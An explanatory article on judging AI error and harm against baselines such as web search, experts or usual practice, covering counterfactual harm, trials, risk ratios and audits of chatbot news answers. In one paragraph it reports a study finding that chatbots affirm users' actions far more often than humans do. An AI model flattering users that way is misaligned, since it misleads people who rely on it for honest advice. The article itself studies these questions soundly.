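# Measuring AI safety and reliability against non-AI baselines

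## What a baseline is and how it changes a result

Researchers can report an AI system's rate of error or harm on its own, or compare it with a baseline, which is a reference point such as a web search, a professional, an older system or no help at all. They make these comparisons in accuracy tests, in randomised trials in medicine and biosecurity, and with records from systems already in use. AI companies and lawmakers have also written baselines into their rules. The choice of baseline matters because the same error rate can count as an improvement against one baseline and as a harm against another.

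Google's AI Overviews are a good example. These are the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, and in February 2026 about 9% of them were wrong on a test by the AI startup Oumi, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. In October 2025, when the Overviews ran on an older model, Oumi had measured 15%, so they had clearly improved. Google's own error figure for Gemini 3, the model behind the newer Overviews, is 28% when the model works without search, and beside that 9% looks excellent. (The 28% probably comes from a different set of questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, the test that Oumi used in full.)

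Compared with people, 9% looks poor. OpenAI made SimpleQA in 2024 by hiring "AI trainers" to browse the web and write short factual questions (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that another trainer answered 1,000 of the questions and an automatic grader marked 5.6% of the answers wrong. That figure overstates the trainer's errors. When the researchers checked the 56 misses by hand, they attributed 15 to the grader and 28 to faulty questions, which leaves 13 real mistakes, or 1.3%. But the test also favours people, because a question was included only if two trainers agreed on the answer and at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models of the time was wrong.

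A 9% error rate can sound alarming when the baseline is perfection. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so Oumi estimated that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate holds only if nearly every search brings up an AI Overview and if real searches resemble SimpleQA questions, which Google denies.

None of these figures shows how often people reach a wrong answer by reading the links instead of the summary, as most Google users would probably do if there were no summary. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The Overview read "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased", directly above a Daily Mail article with Hogan's death in the headline. Ordinary search would have served Punwasi better, but one anecdote can't show whether it would serve most people better.

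### Absolute and marginal risk

A bare error rate measures absolute risk, the total probability or amount of harm. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with an AI system and the risk under a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and the evidence on them is thin, so nobody can reliably estimate the total, but people can often still tell which of two situations is worse.

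Absolute risk is easy to confuse with risk relative to a "no help" baseline. People who get no help also come to harm, sometimes a lot of it, and only the relative measure subtracts that harm.

### The effect of an AI system

A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the AI. It gives the effect of an AI system a short formula:

effect = E[Y with AI] − E[Y with the alternative]

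Y is the outcome for one person, for example 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and E[…] is the average over a population. With this coding, each average is an error rate, and a negative effect means the AI reduces errors. The formula is standard in medicine, where *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* uses it to compare new treatments with standard ones.

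Half of the formula is about the alternative to the AI, so changing the alternative changes the effect. Tappin stresses in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that this can change the effect's sign as well as its size. Tappin compares this to drug trials, where the same drug can look beneficial against a placebo but useless or harmful against the standard of care, meaning the treatment a patient would normally receive.

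Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the AI. If someone asks a chatbot about chest pain tonight, we can't see what would have happened if they hadn't. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a primer for mental health researchers, treats this as a missing data problem, because one of the two outcomes is always absent. Comparing people who chose the AI with people who didn't is a poor substitute, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, sicker patients may be more willing to try something new, which would make it look worse than it is.

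The comparison requires "exchangeability", which *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* defines roughly as the condition that if the two groups had swapped treatments, each would have had the other's results. Researchers usually achieve this by randomising who gets the AI, so that on average the groups match even on traits that nobody thought to measure. This shows the average effect of the AI but not its effect on any individual.

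### Control groups, uplift and baselines

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described one such trial. Researchers randomly divided 153 novices into a group with language models and a group with only the internet. For eight weeks, the novices did basic laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The people without language models were the control group, meaning the participants in a study who do not get the AI under test. This type of control group is called an internet-only control because its members may use ordinary web search and video but no AI models.

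Uplift is how much access to AI changes what people can do, compared with a control group. In this trial, the models showed signs of helping at individual steps, but the researchers found no significant effect on success across the three core tasks together.

Uplift can be zero or negative, which makes the word awkward. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running these trials, and they call "human uplift study" a misnomer for this reason. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect", which implies no direction, and criticizes OpenAI for using "uplift" to mean the change from one model version to the next, measured without human participants.

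Paskov and colleagues also distinguish control groups from baselines. A control group is used within one study to identify the effect of the AI, while a baseline is a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. A control group's result can later become a baseline. According to METR's account, the virus trial established a baseline for novice ability, which people had disagreed about, and later researchers can compare their own results with it. They should do so with some caution because, as one interviewee pointed out, people who take part in the same study again six months later will know language models better and will perform differently.

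Some researchers use "baseline" in a third sense, to mean a measurement of the participants before the study starts. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that this measurement can't replace a randomised control group. People may improve over eight weeks in a laboratory whether or not they have a chatbot, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute all of the improvement to the chatbot.

A control group also has to be described, because it is never truly without help. Another interviewee mentioned studies of Copilot, an AI coding assistant: programmers had autocomplete long before Copilot came along, so any measured gain is a gain over autocomplete. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes that researchers fit a result into one sentence with the population, the AI, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period all in it. For the virus trial it might run: among 153 novices, eight weeks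 of access to language models of mid-2025 caused no significant change in completion of three core laboratory tasks, compared with the internet alone. (A full version would give the estimate and its confidence interval too.)

### Confidence intervals

Every study uses a sample of people or questions, and a different sample could have given a different result. A confidence interval indicates how much the result might vary for this reason. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

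In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (2021), 91 American adults with no medical background judged how urgently 45 fictitious patients needed care. They were right 60.9% of the time on average, with a 95% interval from 59.5% to 62.3%. This is a human baseline, the measured performance of people (often experts, though not here) on the tasks given to a machine. The 15 symptom checkers tested, online tools that predate chatbots, averaged 58%. Because there were few of them and their results differed widely, the same calculation gives an interval of very roughly 51% to 65%. The study treats the two results as similar, which seems right.

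In a trial, the interval that matters is the one around the difference between the groups. If 30% of the control group and 20% of the group with AI make an error, and each group has 200 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points fewer errors with AI. With 100 people in each group, it runs from about 22 points fewer to 2 points more, so the trial cannot rule out that the AI did slight harm.

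Confidence intervals account only for random sampling error. Oumi asked 4,326 questions, enough to put the 9% figure between about 8% and 10%, but a narrow interval doesn't address Google's objection that they were the wrong questions.

### When people have different alternatives

The formula above has a single alternative in it, while real users have several. Without an AI some would search, some would ring a professional and some would shrug and wait. For a mixed population the baseline is an average, weighted by how many people would have done each thing:

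effect = AI's error rate − Σ (share who would have used the alternative × error rate of that alternative)

The sign Σ means a sum over all the alternatives. Take an invented AI service that advises people whether they need a doctor and errs in 20% of cases. The other figures are invented too:

| Without the AI, people would | Error rate | Share in Town A | Share in Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| search the web | 30% | 50% | 20% |
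| call a nurse line | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| do nothing | 45% | 30% | 10% |

In Town A, the baseline error rate is 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 45 = 30.5%. The AI errs in 20% of cases, so using it lowers the error rate by 10.5 percentage points. In Town B, the baseline is 0.2 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 45 = 17.5%, so the same AI raises the error rate by 2.5 points. The results differ because 70% of people in Town B would otherwise have called a nurse, compared with 20% in Town A.

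The average hides the fact that, in both towns, the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% for people who would have called the nurse line. In Town A they are a fifth of the population, and the large gains among people who would have done nothing (45% down to 20%) outweigh their loss. The AI would stop being a net benefit in Town A if callers rose to about 61% of the population and everyone else stayed split between searching and doing nothing in the same proportions.

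In the weighted formula, the 10% for the nurse line has to be the error rate for the people who would have called it, with their particular complaints. If callers tend to have harder cases than searchers, a figure from some other group of patients will be misleading. The AI's 20% has to be measured across the whole mix of people who use it. The share of users who would have turned to each alternative also has to be estimated, and in practice this is often the weakest part of the calculation.

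Real error rates also vary widely. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Language models, which are now old, were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%, and symptom apps in 11.5% to 90.0%. Because the apps differ so much, "better than a symptom app" means very little unless we know which app was used.

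### Ratios and differences

The formulas above subtract one rate from another. Researchers often report a risk ratio instead, which is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in another. The difference and the ratio can give readers opposite impressions of the same result.

| Rate under the baseline | Rate with AI | Risk ratio | Difference | Extra cases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
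| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 | 0.3 points | 3 |
| 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 10 points | 100 |

"AI quadruples the risk" is true of the top row and sounds far worse than anything one could say about the bottom row, even though over thirty times as many additional people are harmed in the bottom row. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

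A difference can also mislead by looking too small to matter. If the outcome in the top row is death and 10 million people use the system, a difference of 0.3 percentage points is 30,000 deaths.

Ratios also depend on whether one counts failures or successes. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the error rate of Google's AI Overviews fell from 15% to 9%, a cut of 40%, while their accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, an increase of 7%. Both descriptions are correct, so a press office can choose either one. The difference is 6 percentage points in both cases. It is safest to print both rates so that readers can calculate the ratios themselves.

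### The main baselines

Most studies and policies use one of six baselines, and each suits a different question.

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Are people better off with the AI than with no help at all? |
| Web search | Does the AI add anything to what people can find for themselves? |
| Usual practice | Should the AI replace the way people do this now? |
| Expert | Is the AI as good as someone with training? |
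| Ideal performer | How much error remains? |
| Earlier or rival AI | Does this system change anything, given the AI that people already have? |

When an organisation wants to replace a process with an AI, the natural baseline is usual practice, which in medicine is the standard of care. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MARIA* that the organisation must make this comparison before it deploys the AI, but note that it often lacks the data. The right answers may arrive years late or never, or cost too much to establish. People may also regard a long-standing process as safe by convention without ever having measured its errors, which leaves no error rate to compare with the AI's.

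An expert baseline measures skill. It shows what would have happened without the AI only for people who would otherwise have reached an expert, and how much weight this should carry is disputed. A baseline of ideal performance is hard to apply because few tests are free enough of errors to allow a perfect score. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are flawed, so someone who knew everything would still lose marks.

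Comparisons with other AI systems are the least settled. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that the baseline could be the world with or without current AI, and that a world with AI might or might not include the company's own earlier models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines the usual terms. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI models, for example with the tools of 2023, and a post-AI baseline is the world as it is, including the models already available. A new model might add much risk compared with the tools of 2023 but almost none compared with rival models. Developers do not all choose the same baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), so two companies that each report a small marginal risk may be making quite different claims.

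## Should AI be judged against what it replaces?

Each of the main baselines suits some question, so the argument is about which question matters. Tappin holds that no counterfactual is intrinsically more correct than another, but that for measuring how chatbots affect people and society, the only right baseline is what those people would otherwise have done. A study in *Science* found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Someone who has fallen out with a relative would more likely confide in a spouse or a friend, who may flatter them as much as a chatbot does.

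The argument is strongest where the alternative is poor. Human therapists are in short supply, so for some people the alternative to a therapy chatbot may be months of waiting. Withholding a tool also harms people, but this harm is hard to see because people don't file complaints about advice they never got. Banning the hypothetical advice service would cause 105 more wrong decisions per 1,000 people in Town A, but prevent 25 per 1,000 in Town B.

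That settles how to measure an effect but not when the effect counts as harming someone, which philosophers have debated at length.

### The counterfactual account of harm

Philosophers have a version of Tappin's idea called the counterfactual comparative account of harm. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if they would be better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, meaning the world most like ours apart from the missing event. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone a mole is harmless therefore harms them only if they would have fared better without it, for example by showing the mole to a doctor.

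The account has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the account implies that Alice did not harm him. Eve didn't harm him either, since she took nothing.

The same thing can happen with two AI companies. Suppose one company's model gives a poisoner a usable recipe, and a rival's model would otherwise have given the same recipe ten minutes later. The victim would have been poisoned either way, so on this account the first company did no harm, and the rival did nothing. Immerman writes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that such cases have led some philosophers to suggest giving up the account, and maybe even the notion of harm.

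In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) address this problem by holding Eve's behaviour fixed. They ask what would have happened if Alice had not robbed Bob and Eve had still stayed away, as she did. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. They call this the direct harm, whereas the total harm also takes into account how Eve would have reacted.

They don't recommend the direct measure everywhere, though. In another of their cases, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The direct measure holds Eve's behaviour fixed and therefore counts Alice's shot as harmful. The total measure does not, which seems right here. The two stories have the same causal structure, so no formula based only on that structure can give the intuitive answer in both.

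For the poisoner's recipe, the right measure depends on who is asking. A company deciding whether to refuse needs the total measure, because it shows whether refusing would protect anybody. A court that wants to know who supplied the poisoner needs the direct measure. A regulator can also treat the two companies as a group and conclude that together they did harm, because the victim would be well if neither had helped. This suits a regulator because, unlike either company, it can bind both.

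The claim that a rival would have helped is also usually a guess. If there was a 90% chance that the poisoner would have found the recipe elsewhere, the first company still added a tenth of the expected harm. It may have added more, since a refusal would have delayed the poisoner.

In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student in philosophy, argues that the trouble extends beyond odd cases because in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. This seems plausible for chatbots. A user who asked a chatbot about chest pain at midnight might otherwise have phoned a doctor or gone to bed, and there may be no fact about which. Trials avoid much of this difficulty because they only need the average result in each group.

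### Harms and benefits that cancel out

Averages have a weakness of their own, which the formal definition by Richens and colleagues brings out. They compare how well off each person is, U, with how well off the same person would have been under some default action:

expected harm = E[max(0, U under the default − U as things are)]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U as things are − U under the default)]

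Because of the "max", people who gain count as zero in the harm line, and people who lose count as zero in the benefit line. Benefit minus harm equals the difference in average U, which is all an ordinary treatment effect measures.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A harsh treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

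| Per 100 patients | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by it who would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | – | – |
| Mild treatment | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Harsh treatment | 80 | 40 | 10 |

The harsh treatment kills 20 patients, 10 of whom would have died of the disease anyway. Both treatments raise survival by 30 in 100, so they would score equally in a trial, but doctors prefer the mild one.

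A trial can't fill in the last column because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. If we know only the survival rates, then out of every 100 patients, the harsh treatment might have killed anywhere from 0 to 20 who would otherwise have lived. Narrowing that range requires a model of how the treatment works.

Richens and colleagues also let a decision-maker give extra weight to harm by subtracting λ times the harm from U. Any λ above zero favours the mild treatment. They applied this to a dose-response model for the drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. They found that a somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2%, a trade-off that the average effect alone would not have shown.

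The definition still needs a default, and Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever uses it. They return to the golf clubs example to show that this choice can determine whether the same action, with the same outcome, counts as harm. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set, the natural default is that she gives him nothing, so she does him no harm. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands over the clubs, so keeping them harms him.

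*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition of harm that compares the outcome with a default level of well-being, so it also requires choosing a baseline. In discussing euthanasia, the paper acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about the default and therefore about whether anyone was harmed.

The two golf-club stories differ in what Alice owes Bob, but Tappin's test uses only a forecast of what she would otherwise have done. A company that offers a free symptom chatbot hasn't promised anyone a nurse. A hospital that has promised its patients a nurse and gives them a chatbot instead is more like the clerk, even if it would otherwise have closed the line for lack of money.

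### The HIV trials of the 1990s

Medical researchers argued over this distinction in 1997. A 1994 trial had shown that the drug zidovudine (AZT) made pregnant women with HIV less likely to pass the virus to their babies. The full course cost about $800, according to The New York Review of Books, which was too much for poor countries. Researchers in southern Africa and Thailand therefore tested a short course that cost $50, and nearly all of these researchers gave the control group a placebo.

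Two doctors from the campaign group Public Citizen objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard* (1997) summarises their article, which discussed 15 studies and accused the US government of funding unethical experiments while largely ignoring safer methods. An editorial in the same issue, by Angell (1997), took their side. It accused the researchers of "a callous disregard of their welfare", meaning the women's, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?* recounts. (In the Tuskegee study, American researchers left men with syphilis untreated.)

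Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the two US agencies that sponsored the research, appealed to the local standard of care, which did not include the full course. *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997) also argues that nobody had shown that the full course worked in poor countries, that these countries couldn't afford it anyway, and that a placebo trial would give a definite answer about whether the drug was safe and effective where people would use it. The Wilson Quarterly adds that the full course required more medical monitoring than these countries could provide, and that a placebo trial would finish sooner and so spare more infants.

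The first result, in February 1998, showed that the short course roughly halved transmission (Rutter 1998, *BMJ*). This was the right comparison for a Thai health minister, who had to choose between the short course and what Thai women were already getting. A trial against the full course would have measured how much less protection the cheaper course gave, which matters less to someone who can't afford the full one.

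The result did not end the dispute, and there is no reason it should have, because the critics were asking what researchers owed the women in the control group. Those women would not have received AZT without the trial, but once there was one, the sponsors could have paid for the drug, so the baseline of no AZT was partly the sponsors' own decision.

Research-ethics rules have since moved back and forth. The 2002 guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), *International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research Involving Human Subjects*, cite trials of this kind as a reason for the revision. The 2016 version, *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, takes what it calls "a middle stance". As a rule, the control group must get an established effective treatment. Researchers may withhold it only if they have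 compelling scientific reasons and doing so results in no more than a minor increase above minimal risk.

Leaving a pregnant woman with HIV untreated would surely fail that second condition. But the guidelines have a separate discussion of countries that can't provide the established treatment, which describes the controversy without resolving it. They require a local ethics committee to seek expert advice on whether a placebo trial would serve the country's needs, and to check what care participants will get afterwards.

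The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the other main code, has had similar problems. RedBioética UNESCO (2024), a Latin American bioethics network, complains that the 2008 and 2013 versions loosened the protections on placebo use, though it still prefers the Declaration to other international standards. When the Association revised the text again in 2024, it held a meeting in São Paulo on the ethics of placebos (World Medical Association, *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, 2024).

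### When the status quo is bad

The HIV dispute raises the worry that the worse people's current options are, the more easily a bad product passes a relative test. An AI that errs in 40% of cases would still help the people in Town A who would otherwise do nothing and be wrong 45% of the time.

The 2016 CIOMS guidelines address a similar problem. Researchers often call a risk minimal if it resembles the risks of daily life, but daily life is more dangerous for some people than for others. The guidelines tell ethics committees to compare a study's risks with the daily risks of an average healthy person, so that nobody faces more risk in a study merely because they are poor and live near unsafe roads. They also rule out comparisons with activities whose risks are unacceptable.

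Tappin accepts part of this. Political advertising is full of spin, so a persuasive chatbot could be more honest than the average advert and still mislead people. Tappin thinks we should want it to do better. Similarly, a self-driving car could be safer than a human driver, the usual standard, and still not be as safe as we should want.

Still, rejecting the AI with a 40% error rate would leave people who do nothing with their 45% error rate. A better response is to also compare the AI with the version the company could have released. If a month's work could cut the error rate to 20%, releasing the 40% version as the final product leaves users with an error rate 20 percentage points higher than they could have had. The company can't justify that difference by comparing its product only with doing nothing.

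### One model, millions of users

A faulty AI model may miss the same kind of cancer at every clinic that uses it, whereas a radiologist who misses cancers affects one clinic. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, raised this point and thought systematic AI errors could be catastrophic.

Suppose human readers and an AI each read a million scans a year and misread 1% of them on average. If the human errors are independent, the total will be within a few hundred of 10,000 almost every year. The AI could reach the same average by working perfectly for 99 years and misreading every scan in the hundredth. A relative test based on average error rates would give both the same result, but most health services would care about the difference.

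Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two independent readers each miss 10% of cancers, together they miss only 1%, but two copies of the same model may miss the same 10%.

But engineers can fix a shared error once for everybody, whereas a thousand radiologists have to learn separately. Human errors aren't fully independent either, because doctors read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. The objection is therefore a reason to compare AI and people in the worst plausible year as well as the average one, not a reason to require a lower average error rate from AI.

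Scale also affects the number of decisions. A cheap AI that halves the error rate but triples the number of consultations produces 50% more errors in total. Whether that is bad depends on what the new users would have done without the AI, which is Tappin's question again.

### New victims

Total harm can fall while some people become worse off. In Town A, for example, the error rate doubles for callers who switch from a nurse to a chatbot. The harsh treatment also leaves some people worse off. Compared with no treatment, it saves 40 patients and kills 10, and the higher survival rate doesn't resolve the complaint of those 10.

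But refusing the treatment also has victims, namely the 40. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, refusing it makes sense only if λ is above 3, which means that a death the treatment causes counts more than four times as much as a death it prevents. Some extra weight seems reasonable, but four times is a lot. The weight should probably be higher for people who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians near someone else's self-driving car, than for patients who can decline a drug.

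People's circumstances affect which errors they will tolerate. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Respondents who had been out of work in the past ten years were more willing to let a hiring algorithm rate unsuitable applicants as suitable, an error that could get them a job. Richer respondents accepted fewer errors in credit scoring. A single overall error rate can't represent all of these interests.

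### Someone to answer for mistakes

A doctor who makes a bad mistake may have to explain it, pay damages or stop practising. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions that involve AI, and 9% did not. They were much more divided on accuracy: 36% leaned towards thinking AI makes fewer errors than doctors, 29% leaned the other way, and 35% were ambivalent.

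A comparison of error rates already includes some of the benefit of accountability. If fear of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful, their measured error rate is lower, so treating accountability as a separate advantage would count that benefit twice. Error rates don't include compensation or explanations given after an error, but a law can provide both for AI by making the company or the hospital liable. The accountability objection is also weak where the alternative is a web search or a friend's opinion, since neither can lose a licence.

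### How many errors people accept

Many people, including clinicians, say that machines should make fewer errors than humans. Most of the Swedish interviewees expected medical technology to work without error but found a radiologist's mistakes understandable. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* covered eye doctors, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists. Of these, 64.1% wanted an AI that screens for disease to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of an AI that supports diagnosis. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said the AI's error rate would have to match that of the best dermatologist.

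Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, surveyed radiology staff at their Copenhagen hospital, which had begun using an AI to diagnose knee arthritis from X-rays. The AI had misdiagnosed its first patient. At a morning conference, the researchers asked staff what error rate was acceptable for human readers of such X-rays, and then for an AI. The average answers were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

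The poll was small, with 44 people in the analysis, and everyone answered the question about humans first. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded one person who would have accepted a 30% error rate from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would make the averages about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, shrinking the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3. Neither the AI nor human readers met the staff's limit for AI, since the AI had erred in 13% of cases in an earlier test and human readers in 10% to 14%.

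Rebitschek and colleagues used a stronger design, randomly assigning people to answer questions about either algorithms or human experts, so most respondents saw no direct comparison. In one question, respondents imagined 100 offenders who would reoffend and said how many a computer program (or an expert) could acceptably clear by mistake. Other questions were about job applicants and healthy living. People expected algorithms to be wrong about 20% to 30% of the time but would accept error rates of only 5% to 7%.

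Rebitschek and colleagues found no consistent difference between how many errors people accepted from algorithms and from experts. Respondents over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans than from algorithms, while younger respondents accepted about four more from algorithms.

Differences in study design may explain much of the disagreement. The Copenhagen poll put humans and AI side by side, which encourages people to give a different number for each. When people judge only one, or weigh several features at once, the gap mostly disappears. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* had patients with an eye disease rank combinations of features. Whether a human or an AI made the decision mattered much less to them than the error rate and whether anyone checked the result. They hardly cared whether the checker was human. Yet several patients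 wrote in their comments that AI should not be used at all.

The kind of error also affects how people judge AI. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked people to rate AI systems that look for people in images. A perfect system scored 95.0 on average. Systems that missed people scored 66.2 when the misses were plausible and 53.0 when they were implausible. Some of the extra harshness toward implausible misses is sensible, because an AI that overlooks a person in plain view may have a flaw that nobody understands and could fail again where no one expects it.

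These surveys measure what people will tolerate, which is weak evidence of what they should accept. Taken literally, a limit of 5% to 7% would also rule out many human experts, even though someone still has to decide which prisoners to release.

### Which test for which decision

A patient deciding whether to use a chatbot should compare it with what they would otherwise do, which may be to spend the night worrying. A hospital considering replacing its nurse line with AI also needs a comparison, but it should compare the AI with the service it owes its patients and look separately at groups who might be worse off. A company choosing between two versions of its own product should compare them with each other, since both may be better than nothing.

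Absolute risk matters when someone has to prepare for harm or decide whether a danger is tolerable. An insurer needs to know how many claims will arrive, regardless of how many there would have been without AI. If a new model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 10.1%, its marginal risk is small, but a government should be far more worried about the 10%.

Releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon calls for both tests. Marginal risk shows whether holding the model back would protect anyone, given what rivals already offer. But suppose ten companies release models in turn, and each adds half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster. If each company measures only its own addition, all ten pass a one-point limit while the total rises by five points. Risk can also build up this way when companies lower their safeguards because a rival has done so. To detect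 the buildup, somebody has to measure the total against a world without any of the ten models, or set a limit on absolute risk.

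## Accuracy tests with no baseline, a search baseline and an expert baseline

The simplest way to measure an AI system is to give it questions and score its answers. These tests are cheap to run because they involve no users, but they can't show what people do with the answers, and people using a model often do worse than the model does alone. Some of these tests have no baseline, while others compare the model's score with that of a search engine or experts.

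### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a large audit with no baseline. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?". Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own articles where possible. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

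They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included links to pages that didn't support the claim. Significant inaccuracies, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader, affected 20%. The 20% figure is therefore a better measure of how often the assistants get the news wrong than the headline 45%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of the next assistant, mostly because of sourcing. But the rate of significant inaccuracies was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants.

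Even without a comparison, an audit like this shows developers where the errors are. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants often failed on news that had changed. Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current Pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.

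A repeated audit can also track progress, if the rounds are compared carefully. In the BBC's part of the data, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. But the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants, which may understate the progress, and the second round probably had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which may overstate it. The share with significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the 95% interval for that change runs from roughly a 13-point fall to a 1-point rise.

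The audit can't show whether people who ask an assistant end up worse informed than people who read a news site, search the web or ignore the news. The broadcasters concluded that assistants are still not a reliable way to get news, which judges them against the ideal performer. They acknowledge that all media organisations occasionally make the same types of error, and add that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them. They could have measured how often these errors occur by mixing unlabelled answers written by journalists, or the text of the top search results, with the assistants' answers. A blind comparison would have been especially valuable because the broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers.

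In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's coverage of an EBU event in Geneva, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still used the 2025 figures.

In a newer audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. Some gave outdated information as current, or described the rules in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, similarly reports that chatbots can get facts right while failing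 on context and judgement. Full Fact says it holds chatbots to "the same high standards we expect from people in public life", which is a kind of baseline but is hard to quantify.

### Wikipedia against Britannica

Twenty years earlier, the journal *Nature* had shown how counting a rival's errors can add to an accuracy test. *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005) reported that *Nature* had sent experts pairs of articles on scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. The journal received 42 usable reviews.

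The reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in the Wikipedia articles, about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, about three per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia. Compared with Britannica, the most respected alternative, Wikipedia had about one more error per article. Without that comparison, Wikipedia's count would have confirmed many people's suspicions about an encyclopaedia that anyone can edit.

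In an angry 2006 reply, *Fatally Flawed*, Britannica said that dozens of its supposed errors were not errors, and that some of the texts *Nature* had sent to reviewers did not come from the encyclopaedia itself. *Nature* stood by the comparison. The complaint about the texts is serious, because a baseline has to be what people would really use. The complaint about the errors matters less than it seems to, because the reviewers did not know whose article they were reading, so a fussy reviewer would have inflated both counts. The EBU audit had no baseline, so if its journalists were too strict, the 45% is too high and the data would not show it.

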